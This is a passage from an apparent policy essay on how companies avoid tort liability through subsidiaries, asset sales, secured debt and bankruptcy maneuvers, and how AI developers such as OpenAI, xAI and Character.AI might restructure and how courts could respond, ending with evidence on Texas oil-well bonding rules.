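The strongest evidence on parent companies comes from a legal change that made their existing subsidiaries better at shielding them from liability. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for the sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, the government often tried to make its parent pay as an operator of the site. The law didn't define an operator, and the regional federal appeals courts (circuits) disagreed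 about when a parent counted as one.

| Circuits | When a parent was liable as an operator before 1998 |
|---|---|
| Fourth, Eighth, Ninth | It had the power to control the subsidiary |
| First, Second, Third, Eleventh | It actually controlled the subsidiary |
| The others | Only if a court could pierce the corporate veil, for example because of fraud |

In June 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about a chemical plant in Michigan. Since then, a parent has been liable only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable. A parent can therefore decide how much its subsidiary spends on preventing pollution and leave the subsidiary to pay for any pollution that occurs.

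Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the disagreement between the circuits as an experiment. The ruling gave parents new protection in the seven circuits with broad tests but changed little in the others, where parents were already protected. The plant's location determined which test applied, so one parent could own plants in both groups of circuits. They compared how pollution changed at plants in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. Because they compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, a parent's financial troubles or a national change in the use of a chemical shouldn't affect the result.

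They report that ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. It rose by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. It did not rise at plants without a parent company, which is good evidence against a regional boom or other local cause. Output and employment didn't change.

Plants did put less effort into preventing pollution. Akey and Appel found that plants became 15% to 17% less likely to report improvements to their production processes, such as better equipment or reaction controls, but didn't cut back on cheaper measures such as record-keeping and maintenance schedules. Investors seem to have understood the case's value to parent companies. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than others around the Supreme Court hearing, when the justices' questions may have hinted at the outcome.

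### How solid the pollution figure is

The 5% to 9% figure is less reliable than it looks. About 85% of the observations are zeros, because most plants release most of their chemicals into the air or water, or send them elsewhere. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, an increase from zero to 10 pounds of waste counts as much as one from 10,000 to 110,000 pounds. The percentages are also relative to the average logarithm, so they don't mean that the plants dumped 5% to 9% more waste by weight.

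Other economists re-ran one of the regressions on the same data with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them. The estimated effect became slightly negative, but it was so imprecise that the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so the re-run doesn't show that the ruling had no effect. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, also show that the Poisson model can perform badly when data contain many zeros and vary much more at some levels than others, though they didn't test it on this pollution data.

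The evidence for the fall in prevention is stronger. It is based on whether plants reported a process improvement, so it doesn't depend on how researchers treat zeros. This finding also matters most for the theory, which predicts that a company with less to lose will spend less on care. It is uncertain how much extra pollution followed.

Lee and Bansal found a similar pattern in a study that didn't involve a change in the law. Among the 67 largest American chemical groups, pollution tended to come from companies low in the corporate hierarchy, such as subsidiaries of subsidiaries, especially where environmental rules were strict. Each extra layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is a correlation, and some of it would exist even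 if no company were trying to avoid liability, because holding companies at the top of a group don't usually run factories.

### Selling the dirty plant

A company can also sell a dangerous operation outright. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied American companies' sales of polluting plants. Their 2022 draft covers 888 sales between 2000 and 2020. A publicly reported environmental incident, such as a fine or a campaign against the company, nearly doubled the chance that it would sell a polluting plant. Incidents had no such effect on sales of clean plants, so the companies were singling out polluting plants to sell.

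After a sale, pollution at the plant changed no more than at plants that hadn't been sold. It didn't fall at the buyer's or seller's other plants either. Yet according to Duchin and colleagues, the sellers' environmental ratings improved, and their spending on fines and cleanups fell by more than 70%.

The buyers were often the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. The researchers told ProMarket that this let the seller keep using what the plant produced. If a car company sells its paint factory to a supplier and keeps buying the paint, little changes except who holds the permit.

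The sellers of these plants seem to have been escaping scrutiny more than lawsuits. A seller trying to keep victims from collecting damages would look for a buyer with no money, but these buyers were on average less likely to default than the sellers. They did attract less attention, since they were more likely to be privately owned and less likely to have an environmental rating or a recent incident. Under the Superfund law, a company that sells a site remains responsible for waste dumped while it owned the site, so a sale protects it mainly from liability for what happens afterward.

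Companies choose which plants to sell, and they might have sold the ones that were hardest to clean up. Those plants might have polluted just as much whoever owned them. Even so, the study gives a reason not to judge a company by its own record after it has sold its worst operations.

### Borrowing so that victims are paid last

A company can become judgment-proof by borrowing against its assets, without selling anything or setting up a subsidiary. If it goes bankrupt, secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, get paid from those assets first. Accident victims share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier analyzed how companies can exploit this in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008).

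Suppose the developer in the first section's example, which has $10 billion in assets, borrows $8 billion against its data centers and pays the money to its shareholders. If the accident happens, the lender takes $8 billion and the victims get $2 billion instead of $10 billion. After the payout, the shareholders have only $2 billion left to lose, so the safety measure is worth $10 million a year to them instead of $50 million.

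The lender has little reason to object. If its loan were unsecured, then after an accident it would share the $10 billion with victims owed $100 billion and recover only about $740 million. With a 1% chance of an accident each year, it would need to charge about $73 million a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. Securing the loan saves the company this interest at the victims' expense.

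Che and Spier found a drawback to the obvious remedy of paying victims before secured lenders. For a given amount of debt, secured borrowing encourages more care than unsecured borrowing. Unsecured lenders charge more interest, which reduces shareholders' profits in years without an accident, so shareholders have less to lose from an accident. (The argument would be weaker if lenders could check a company's precautions, since they might then reward care with a lower rate.) But secured debt is so cheap that companies borrow too much of it. Che and Spier therefore suggest letting a company issue secured debt up to a limit and ranking any debt beyond that below victims' claims.

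Their mathematical model doesn't show how many companies borrow for this reason. Companies also borrow for other reasons, including tax deductions, and one that borrows heavily may never have thought about accident victims. One hint comes from Akey and Appel's data, which show that the newly protected subsidiaries became 23% more likely after the Bestfoods ruling to have a credit score that signals a high risk of late payment. Their parents may have been leaving less money in them, although the cost of extra pollution could have had the same effect.

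### Johnson & Johnson's three bankruptcies

Borrowing and selling work best before an accident. Once thousands of people have sued, a company has to deal with their claims. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 claims from people who said its talcum powder had given them cancer, which the company denied and still denies.

Johnson & Johnson responded to lawsuits over its talc powder with a maneuver known as the Texas two-step. Texas law allows a company to divide itself into two and choose which one gets each asset and debt. In October 2021 the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that had sold the powder split in this way. One of the new companies took the business, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which halted the lawsuits even though Johnson & Johnson itself, then worth more than $400 billion, hadn't filed.

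| Filed | Company | Offer to claimants, in present value | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | LTL Management | $2 billion | An appeals court ordered its dismissal in January 2023, because LTL was not in financial distress |
| April 2023 | LTL Management | $8.9 billion | A bankruptcy judge dismissed it in July 2023 for the same reason |
| September 2024 | Red River Talc | About $8 billion | A bankruptcy judge rejected it in March 2025 because of flaws in the claimants' vote and legal protection for companies that weren't bankrupt |

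Johnson & Johnson's first attempt failed because it had promised LTL up to about $61.5 billion in funding, to avoid the accusation that it was abandoning the claimants. The appeals court held that a company with that much money behind it did not need bankruptcy. LTL filed again about two hours after its first case formally ended, this time with weaker financial backing, but the judge decided that it was still too well funded.

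If a subsidiary fails the test because it has too much money, a parent that promises it less gives it a better chance of passing. Judges could prevent this by treating the transfer itself as an abuse, but the first two rulings were based on LTL's finances.

Johnson & Johnson argued, with some merit, that a single settlement would pay claimants sooner and more evenly than trials, in which some juries award enormous sums and others nothing. But almost no talc trials took place for nearly two years, and some of the claimants had advanced cancer. The delay benefited the company even though every attempt failed. The offers also rose after the first defeat, which suggests that the claimants were right to resist.

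Other companies have done better in other courts. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, moved its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. The courts there make it much harder to have a bankruptcy case dismissed at the start, and more than seven years later the claims were still on hold. Only a handful of large companies have tried the two-step, which is expensive, very public and useful mainly when the claims run into billions of dollars.

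### Leaving a bad record behind

Premiums tied to past claims give companies a reason to restructure even when they are not close to bankruptcy. American states charge employers for unemployment insurance largely according to how many of their former workers have claimed benefits. A new employer has no record, so until it builds one it pays a standard rate, which is often much lower than the rate for a company that has laid off many people.

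Suppose an employer with 1,000 workers pays state unemployment tax of 8% on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, or $560,000 a year. If it forms a new company with a starting rate of 2.7% and moves everyone onto that payroll, the bill falls to $189,000, even though the workers still work in the same place for the same boss. The employer could also buy a tiny business with an excellent record and move its workers there.

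Consultants openly sold these schemes under the name SUTA dumping, after the state unemployment tax acts. In a 2003 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, many states said their laws couldn't stop the practice. Other employers, including careful ones that had avoided layoffs, had to make up the lost tax revenue.

Congress responded with the SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004, which required states to change their laws to keep their federal funding for running the program. If a business moves workers to another company with substantially the same owners, managers or control, its record must move with them. Someone who buys a business mainly to get its low rate can't keep that rate. States must also penalize employers who knowingly break these rules and advisers who help them.

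States adopted the rules, and many began using software that searches payroll records for large groups of workers who move from one employer's account to another. The states have used it to catch employers and bill them for unpaid tax. It is harder to tell how much dumping the Act prevented, because the sums recovered include only the schemes that the states found. An employer can still move workers to a company it doesn't own, as warehouses do when they hire temporary workers for dangerous jobs.

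The Act's basic approach seems sound. Its test is who controls the new company, which the state can usually determine from its own files. A court doesn't have to decide whether the company is a sham, which can take years. It also helps that layoffs are easy to count and that the state already knows where everyone works.

### How common avoidance is

Nearly all large companies already have the legal structure needed to avoid liability. Akey and Appel cite a count of more than 50,000 American subsidiaries belonging to the 1,500 companies in a broad stock market index, an average of more than 30 each. Most of these subsidiaries exist for tax, financing or management reasons, but their parents can still benefit from limited liability without making any decision that would look like avoidance. This seems to have happened after Bestfoods, when parents had less reason to pay for prevention at subsidiaries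 they already owned.

Deliberate restructuring is probably much rarer, though there is no reliable count. To restructure, a large company has to find a buyer or split itself up, and it may lose control of something it needs. The firms Gormley and Matsa studied mostly chose to grow instead.

Financial weakness makes avoiding liability more attractive, but its effect depends on who would have to pay. In Akey and Appel's study, the rise in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and it was about three times as large where the parent was close to financial distress. In Gormley and Matsa's study, by contrast, financially weak firms bought safer businesses. The difference may be that liability for a carcinogen threatened the whole company, and with it the managers' jobs, whereas after Bestfoods a cleanup threatened only the subsidiary.

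Executives' pay may also matter. Pollution rose mainly at companies whose top managers gained most from swings in the share price, typically through stock options. Akey and Appel warn that the companies they compared also differed in other ways. Financially strong companies try to avoid liability too. Johnson & Johnson had one of the best credit ratings in the world when it tried the two-step.

Companies can avoid liability most easily when they can separate the dangerous work from the rest of the business and still get the product. Tanker owners could put each ship in its own company because ships don't depend on one another, and companies that sold their polluting plants could keep buying the plants' output. Avoiding liability is also easier when injuries appear long after the dangerous work. It is harder when the parent company's own staff must run that work, because under *Bestfoods*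 that can make the parent liable.

The measured effects are smaller than one might expect from the theory. After Bestfoods, most plants went on preventing pollution much as before, partly because federal waste rules still applied to every working plant, whoever owned it, and inspectors could order a cleanup without waiting for a lawsuit. Losing the threat of liability would presumably matter more in an industry with few such rules.

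## How an AI developer could restructure, and how courts might respond

No AI developer is known to have restructured to escape the cost of an incident. But developers have reorganized for other reasons, and a structure chosen to save tax or raise money can keep victims from collecting damages just as effectively as one designed for that purpose. How much a structure protects a developer depends on what the developer owns and whether it can split up those assets and still do its work.

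### What victims could collect

When a tanker company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the ships. A frontier AI developer has fewer assets that would hold their value. Its main product is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The developer can copy them to another company at almost no cost, and newer models soon make them obsolete. Victims might also struggle to sell the weights. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), a guide to AI bankruptcies, that courts haven't decided whether anyone can still use a model after its training-data licenses end. A buyer could also face copyright claims over its own use of the model.

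AI developers rent much of their computing power. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. SpaceX owns the data center, so people harmed by Anthropic's AI couldn't seize it to collect damages.

They also couldn't seize its researchers. Trout points out that California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. If they had gone, most of what made OpenAI valuable could have moved to Microsoft within days without a sale.

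The remaining assets are the brand, which a catastrophe could make worthless, and cash. Cash is the best asset for victims to collect, but it is also the easiest for the company to pay out before they can collect it.

### A thinly funded subsidiary

A developer could put its riskiest training or testing into a subsidiary with little money. The table applies the running example, in which a $200 million safety measure halves a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion in damage. It also includes a developer rich enough to pay for all the damage, as Anthropic now might be.

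| Who does the risky work | Yearly saving from the measure | Buys it? | Yearly cost of expected damages and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $10 billion | $50 million | No | $100 million |
| Developer with $100 billion | $500 million | Yes | $700 million |
| Subsidiary with $1 billion | $5 million | No | $10 million |

Moving the work into the subsidiary saves the poorer developer $90 million a year and the richer one $690 million. The richer developer would have bought the measure if its own money had been at risk, but the subsidiary doesn't buy it, so the expected harm to society doubles from $500 million a year to $1 billion. A developer's wealth therefore makes it careful only if the company that holds the money also owes the damages.

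The subsidiary would also have no reason to care how far the damage from an accident exceeded its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer picks the more profitable one, because either accident would cost it everything. A subsidiary with $1 billion would likewise be indifferent between a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion one. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. But escaping liability by taking due care is worth at most $10 million a year to this subsidiary, so it still wouldn't spend $200 million on that care.

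The subsidiary would be awkward to run because it would need chips, researchers and the latest model. A cloud company would probably want the parent's guarantee before signing a contract worth billions with a company that has only $1 billion. That guarantee would protect the supplier but give accident victims nothing. Researchers would want shares in the parent, and the parent would want the finished model. It would be much easier to move only the most dangerous tests, such as the hacking evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because they need far less computing power and produce nothing for sale.

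Victims could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and make the parent pay. The rules vary by state. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that Florida law requires a claimant to show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the owner used it fraudulently or for some other improper purpose, and that this caused the claimant's injury. Owning and controlling all the shares isn't enough.

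Complete domination might be fairly easy to prove against an AI developer. The court cited an earlier Florida case in which a parent had paid its subsidiary just enough to cover its bills as they came due, which counted as evidence of domination. A testing subsidiary that earned nothing would have to depend on its parent in much the same way. Improper purpose is harder to prove. Florida's courts say that people may form companies to limit their liability, so a parent that kept proper accounts and never lied to anyone would have a good defense.

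Courts wouldn't have to pierce the veil every time to restore the incentive. If the richer developer in the table thought it had a 40% chance of having to pay for its subsidiary's accident, the safety measure would again be worth about $200 million a year to it. But 40% is high for a remedy that courts treat as exceptional.

Suing the parent for its own conduct may be simpler. If the parent's own engineers designed the test and decided to run it without monitoring, victims can sue the parent for negligence without asking a court to pierce the corporate veil, much as a parent that runs a polluting plant is still liable after *Bestfoods*. Few people at frontier developers know how to run such tests, so the parent's staff would probably be involved. One complaint that Ramakrishnan cites uses a similar argument against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer. It alleges that Microsoft approved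 the release of GPT-4o, the model behind several of the ChatGPT suits, through a safety board the two companies shared, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

Under this kind of liability, a parent that reviews its subsidiary's safety plans might be liable if it approves a bad one, whereas a parent that never reviews them has a better defense. The parent, which has the most safety expertise, would then have a legal reason to keep its experts away from the most dangerous work.

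### A separate owner for the model

A developer could also put its weights and brand into one company, which would license them to another company that ran the chatbot and dealt with users. If families won billions in damages, the chatbot company would go bankrupt. The first company would still own the weights and brand, and could license them to a new company.

Licensing the model to a separate chatbot company would protect the weights well if that company alone had made the mistake, for example by letting children past its age checks. It would work badly if the model was defective, because the company that trained it supplied the defective part. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective.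 A license also doesn't help with accidents in training or testing, which happen before there is anything to license.

Restructuring might help the owner more if courts ever treated frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts don't usually apply this kind of strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. A company that trained a model and handed it over could try to invoke this rule, although victims could still sue it for negligence.

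Bankruptcy is another way to separate a model from the claims against it. A bankrupt company can sell its assets "free and clear," so people with claims against the old company generally can't pursue the buyer for what the old company did. They share the proceeds of the sale instead. If few outsiders know what the weights are worth or have the staff to use them, the former owners could win with a low bid. Spencer Fane notes that the protection may not cover what the buyer does with the model afterward. If a model had encouraged one user's suicide and the buyer put it back online unchanged, the next victim could sue the buyer.

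### Google and Character.AI

Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 is the closest these ideas have come to a test in court. The startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the chatbot model LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint Megan Garcia filed after her son's death, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start their own company. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing.

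Under the 2024 deal, which Garcia valued at $2.7 billion, Google took a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's model and hired the founders and several key employees. Character.AI kept the app, its users and any claims they might bring. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting its brand, then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company." Google told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it hadn't created, designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

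No court decided who was right about the motive, and the deal has other good explanations. Google wanted the researchers, and a license is quicker to arrange than a merger and less likely to attract a long antitrust review. Several large technology companies have made similar deals with AI startups that nobody was suing.

Whatever the motive, the usual remedies fit a deal like this poorly. Veil piercing makes a company's owners pay, and Google says it has no stake in Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Successor liability makes some buyers responsible for a seller's old debts, but normally only if the buyer agreed to take them on, the sale was in effect a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties meant to cheat creditors. Some states, including California, also hold buyers liable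 if they keep making the seller's line of products. Google bought neither the company nor the app, and Character.AI stayed in business for another two years.

Garcia therefore sued Google mainly for its own part in the product, and in May 2025 the court let her go ahead. It held that Google could be liable as a component maker if, as she alleged, Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and provided computing power the company couldn't have done without. Merely publishing research that a startup later used would not have been enough.

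The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. To win on this claim, Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. She pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA and to computing services that Google had tailored to the startup's needs. As a precedent, this could deter safety research, because a developer that had never studied whether users might become too attached to its chatbot would have been harder to sue. Ramakrishnan makes the broader point that liability can discourage companies from investigating their own risks.

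Garcia used veil piercing to try to show that a Florida court had authority over the founders. The court didn't decide whether the founders and the company were legally the same, but gave her 90 days to look for evidence.

At that stage of a lawsuit, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that the court couldn't yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had dealt with the problems found in 2021, which might have changed the result later. The case settled in January 2026, before a court could decide that question, and it isn't clear how much of the money came from Google. Still, the license had not kept Google out of the case, and Google's wealth probably made a decent settlement easier to reach.

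Later claimants are in a worse position, because Character.AI is now bankrupt and lists at most $100 million in assets. Even if it had lost money at its recent rate ever since the Google deal, its losses would have used up less than a tenth of the $2.7 billion. Most of the money must have gone elsewhere, presumably to shareholders.

Creditors can sometimes recover such payments under the law of fraudulent transfer, which despite its name doesn't always require fraud. They can undo a payment that a company made to keep money from them. They can also undo one for which the company got too little in return, if the payment left it insolvent or without enough money for its business. A payout to shareholders brings the company nothing in return, so the dispute would be over whether it had enough left. Character.AI was popular in August 2024, and Garcia didn't sue until October, so a judge might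 well decide that the company did.

Federal bankruptcy law generally allows challenges only to transfers made within two years before the filing, and Character.AI filed 26 months after announcing the deal. But most states allow four years, and creditors can usually rely on state law in a bankruptcy case.

Fraudulent transfer law is even less useful against a subsidiary that was underfunded from the start. If a parent gives a new testing company $1 billion and no more, it hasn't taken anything out of the company, so there is nothing for a court to order returned.

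### Moving the company, or just the lawsuit

A developer could move the part of its business exposed to lawsuits to a country whose courts rarely enforce American judgments. American victims could probably still sue at home, because American courts can usually hear claims against a foreign company that deliberately serves American users. But if they won, they could collect only from assets that an American court could reach, unless a foreign court agreed to enforce the judgment.

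A frontier developer would have to give up a great deal to move beyond the reach of American courts. Its data centers can't move, and many of its researchers live in California and might not want to. As long as the company had American customers, courts could order those customers to pay the victims instead of the company. Moving only the company's registration would therefore achieve very little, and a move large enough to protect its money would disrupt nearly all of its operations.

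Moving a lawsuit to another court is much cheaper. Since November 2024, the terms of the social network X, which xAI owns, have required users to sue in northern Texas. The Entertainment Law Review reports that after a woman sued xAI in New York over sexualized images made by its chatbot, Grok, the company sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken the user agreement.

In a similar case in San José, xAI wants the judge to send the claims to Texas and says that three other judges in the district have already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers say xAI hasn't shown that their clients agreed to the terms. Goldman told KQED that "they're doing a form of judge shopping" (*Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

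A change of court doesn't reduce the assets available to victims, though it can make suing slower and more expensive. The change also binds only people who accepted the terms. One of the four plaintiffs in San José isn't said to have used X, and neither Hugging Face nor a bystander hurt in a larger accident would have accepted any terms.

### xAI and SpaceX

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI for $250 billion in shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the purpose was to combine its rockets and satellites with xAI's models to put AI computing in orbit. xAI also needed the support. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars of debt, strong competitors and regulators looking into Grok's images.

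SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a temporary company to merge with the target, and the target ends up as a subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that this avoided any need to repay xAI's debt early and let xAI's shareholders put off paying tax. It also keeps xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). A corporate lawyer who wasn't speaking for either company said that protection from liability is a key reason to buy a business this way. Neither company commented, and outsiders' information about the structure was indirect or speculative, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026).

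So protection from lawsuits was a recognized benefit of the structure, but there is no public evidence that it was the main purpose. Buyers routinely use triangular mergers, including for companies that nobody is suing.

The deal took nothing away from people with claims against xAI. Ten days before it closed, a woman brought a class action over Grok's images against two xAI companies, in *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026). She had no claim on SpaceX's money before or after the deal. If SpaceX had merged xAI into itself, it would have become responsible for such claims. The combined group had $102 billion in assets and $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, but these totals don't show how much xAI itself holds.

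In practice, claimants may be slightly better off. Some of xAI's bonds rose from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar around the deal, which suggests that investors expected SpaceX to help xAI pay its debts. But SpaceX can choose whether to help. It would probably pay xAI's routine settlements to protect a business it values at $250 billion, but it could refuse to help after an accident that cost more than xAI was worth.

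Victims also can't collect from Musk unless a court pierces the corporate veil or finds that he personally did something wrong, and the San José suit doesn't name him. In 2025, Trout had cited the backing of the world's richest man as one reason xAI seemed much less judgment-proof than other startups.

The arrangement may already have changed. Musk said in May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company," and in July it became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Renaming a company does not change its liabilities. But if Musk's companies dissolved xAI by merging it into SpaceX, SpaceX would take on xAI's liabilities, and victims would be much better off than under the original deal. A merger would also suggest that Musk cares more about running the business as one company than about protecting SpaceX from xAI's lawsuits.

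Even if xAI is a separate subsidiary, SpaceX's shareholders pay for its ordinary lawsuits through the value of their shares. In August SpaceX reported setting aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX also warned investors that inquiries into Grok could lead to lawsuits against SpaceX itself or cost it access to some markets. The Jerusalem Post said it was unclear whether the whole group or only xAI could be shut out. If a government can threaten the rocket and satellite businesses over what a chatbot does, keeping xAI in a separate subsidiary protects them much less.

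### OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 because it wanted a simpler structure that would let it raise far more money. Until then, a nonprofit controlled a business that capped investors' profits. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and it now has ordinary shares without a profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares.

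OpenAI's restructuring seems to have had little effect on the assets that victims could reach. The models, contracts and cash stayed with the business that users deal with. If the new structure lets OpenAI raise more money, victims could have more to collect until it spends that money.

People with claims against the business can't automatically collect from the Foundation just because it owns shares. Plaintiffs have sued it anyway. Ramakrishnan lists two suits from December 2025, *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, the second of which describes the Foundation as the former OpenAI, Inc. An organization that changes its name is still responsible for what it did before, so if the nonprofit's own directors made a careless decision about releasing GPT-4o in 2024, the Foundation could be liable for it. But its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, which would be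 nearly worthless after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt OpenAI.

### Would a developer do it?

Developers could save more by restructuring as they become richer. Their lawyers also set up subsidiaries routinely, and they can copy their product to a new company in an afternoon.

But even the $690 million a year saved in the example is not much to a company like Anthropic. A one-month setback to its whole business could cost about $10 billion over the following year, so a reorganization that delayed everything by just over two days would cancel the first year's savings. Developers use the same chips, staff and models for research, testing and products, and separating them would probably cause a longer delay than that.

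Investors might not welcome such a restructuring either. If a subsidiary of Anthropic caused a disaster, Anthropic's shares would fall no matter which company owed the damages, because customers and regulators would blame Anthropic. Trout similarly criticizes the standard model of judgment-proof companies for counting only the money a company has now and ignoring the future profits it would lose. Those profits account for most of the value of shares in a developer worth more than $1 trillion.

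Customers and employees also have reasons to object to the restructuring. Customers that want an indemnity will insist on one from the company with the money, and employees would prefer shares in the parent to shares in a subsidiary designed to go bankrupt. All these parties can bargain with the developer before an accident, but the strangers who would suffer most from one can't.

A successful developer is therefore unlikely to break itself up just to avoid liability. A failing one has less to lose, which may now be a problem for Character.AI's creditors. A developer could also get much of the benefit without any disruption by moving only its most dangerous tests to a separate company, since these have no customers and need few staff. It could describe the move as a security measure, perhaps correctly, because a separate company with its own network could be a safer place to run the tests.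 A court would then find it very hard to call the purpose improper.

A corporate group that already has a separate AI subsidiary can limit its losses without planning ahead. It can fund the subsidiary while the business is worth more than the claims against it, and stop if an accident makes the claims exceed that value. Fraudulent transfer law works best against companies that rush to move assets after victims have appeared, but a parent that stops funding its subsidiary hasn't moved any assets.

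## Rules meant to stop avoidance, and how they have worked

Courts usually step in only after an accident, when the company that owes damages may have little money left. Before a company starts work, a government can require it to show that it could pay for harm, by providing a bond, deposit, guarantee or insurance policy. Lawyers and economists call this financial assurance. The best evidence on how it affects safety comes from oil and gas wells in Texas.

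### What happened when Texas required bonds

When an oil or gas well reaches the end of its life, the company has to plug it, or it can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging brings in no money, so a small company whose wells are nearly empty may do better to go out of business and leave them to the state as "orphan wells".

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond or an equivalent. With a surety bond, an outside company promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the driller doesn't clean up, so it has a reason to vet the driller first. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a bond's price depended on the driller's safety record and on whether it could afford its environmental costs.

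Drillers had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and drillers couldn't change them, so for most of that year some drillers had bonds while otherwise similar ones didn't yet need them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects using this staggered start and before-and-after comparisons.

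About 15% of drillers left the industry that year, roughly 5 percentage points more than would otherwise have left. The extra exits were mostly among the smallest companies. These figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* and cover drillers that were already producing before 1997, with each year starting in March.

| Size of driller | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
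|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of Texas drillers took in less than about $27,000 a year. Even a modest bond was a serious expense for them.

Before the law, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month. Once all the remaining drillers had bonds, the number fell to about 3. This was partly because fewer companies were leaving, but the number of abandoned wells per lease they had operated also fell by about two-thirds. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which a well gets out of control, fell by 69%. The largest drillers barely changed, which fits the theory, since they could already afford to clean up after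 themselves.

Boomhower checked several of these results against Louisiana, which had a similar industry but not the new Texas rule. The estimates for exits and abandoned wells hardly changed, and the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. The 23% figure for violations is the least certain of the main results, because it is only just statistically significant and the Louisiana comparison doesn't cover it.

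The rule seems to have both made drillers more careful and driven out careless ones, a distinction that matters for AI. According to the American Economic Association, the drillers with the worst environmental records left, and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules. But only about one driller in twenty left because of the rule, and most of those were tiny. They would have had to commit nearly a quarter of all violations for their exit to explain the whole fall in violations, so the drillers that stayed probably improved too.

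Drillers could also have avoided the rule by transferring wells between companies with the same owners, and about one in nine drillers was related to another. When Boomhower repeated the main calculations treating related companies as one, the results were very similar. Leases did change hands unusually often that year, but mostly between unrelated companies, so other companies took over responsibility for some of the wells that departing drillers didn't abandon.

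### The wells Texas still has to plug

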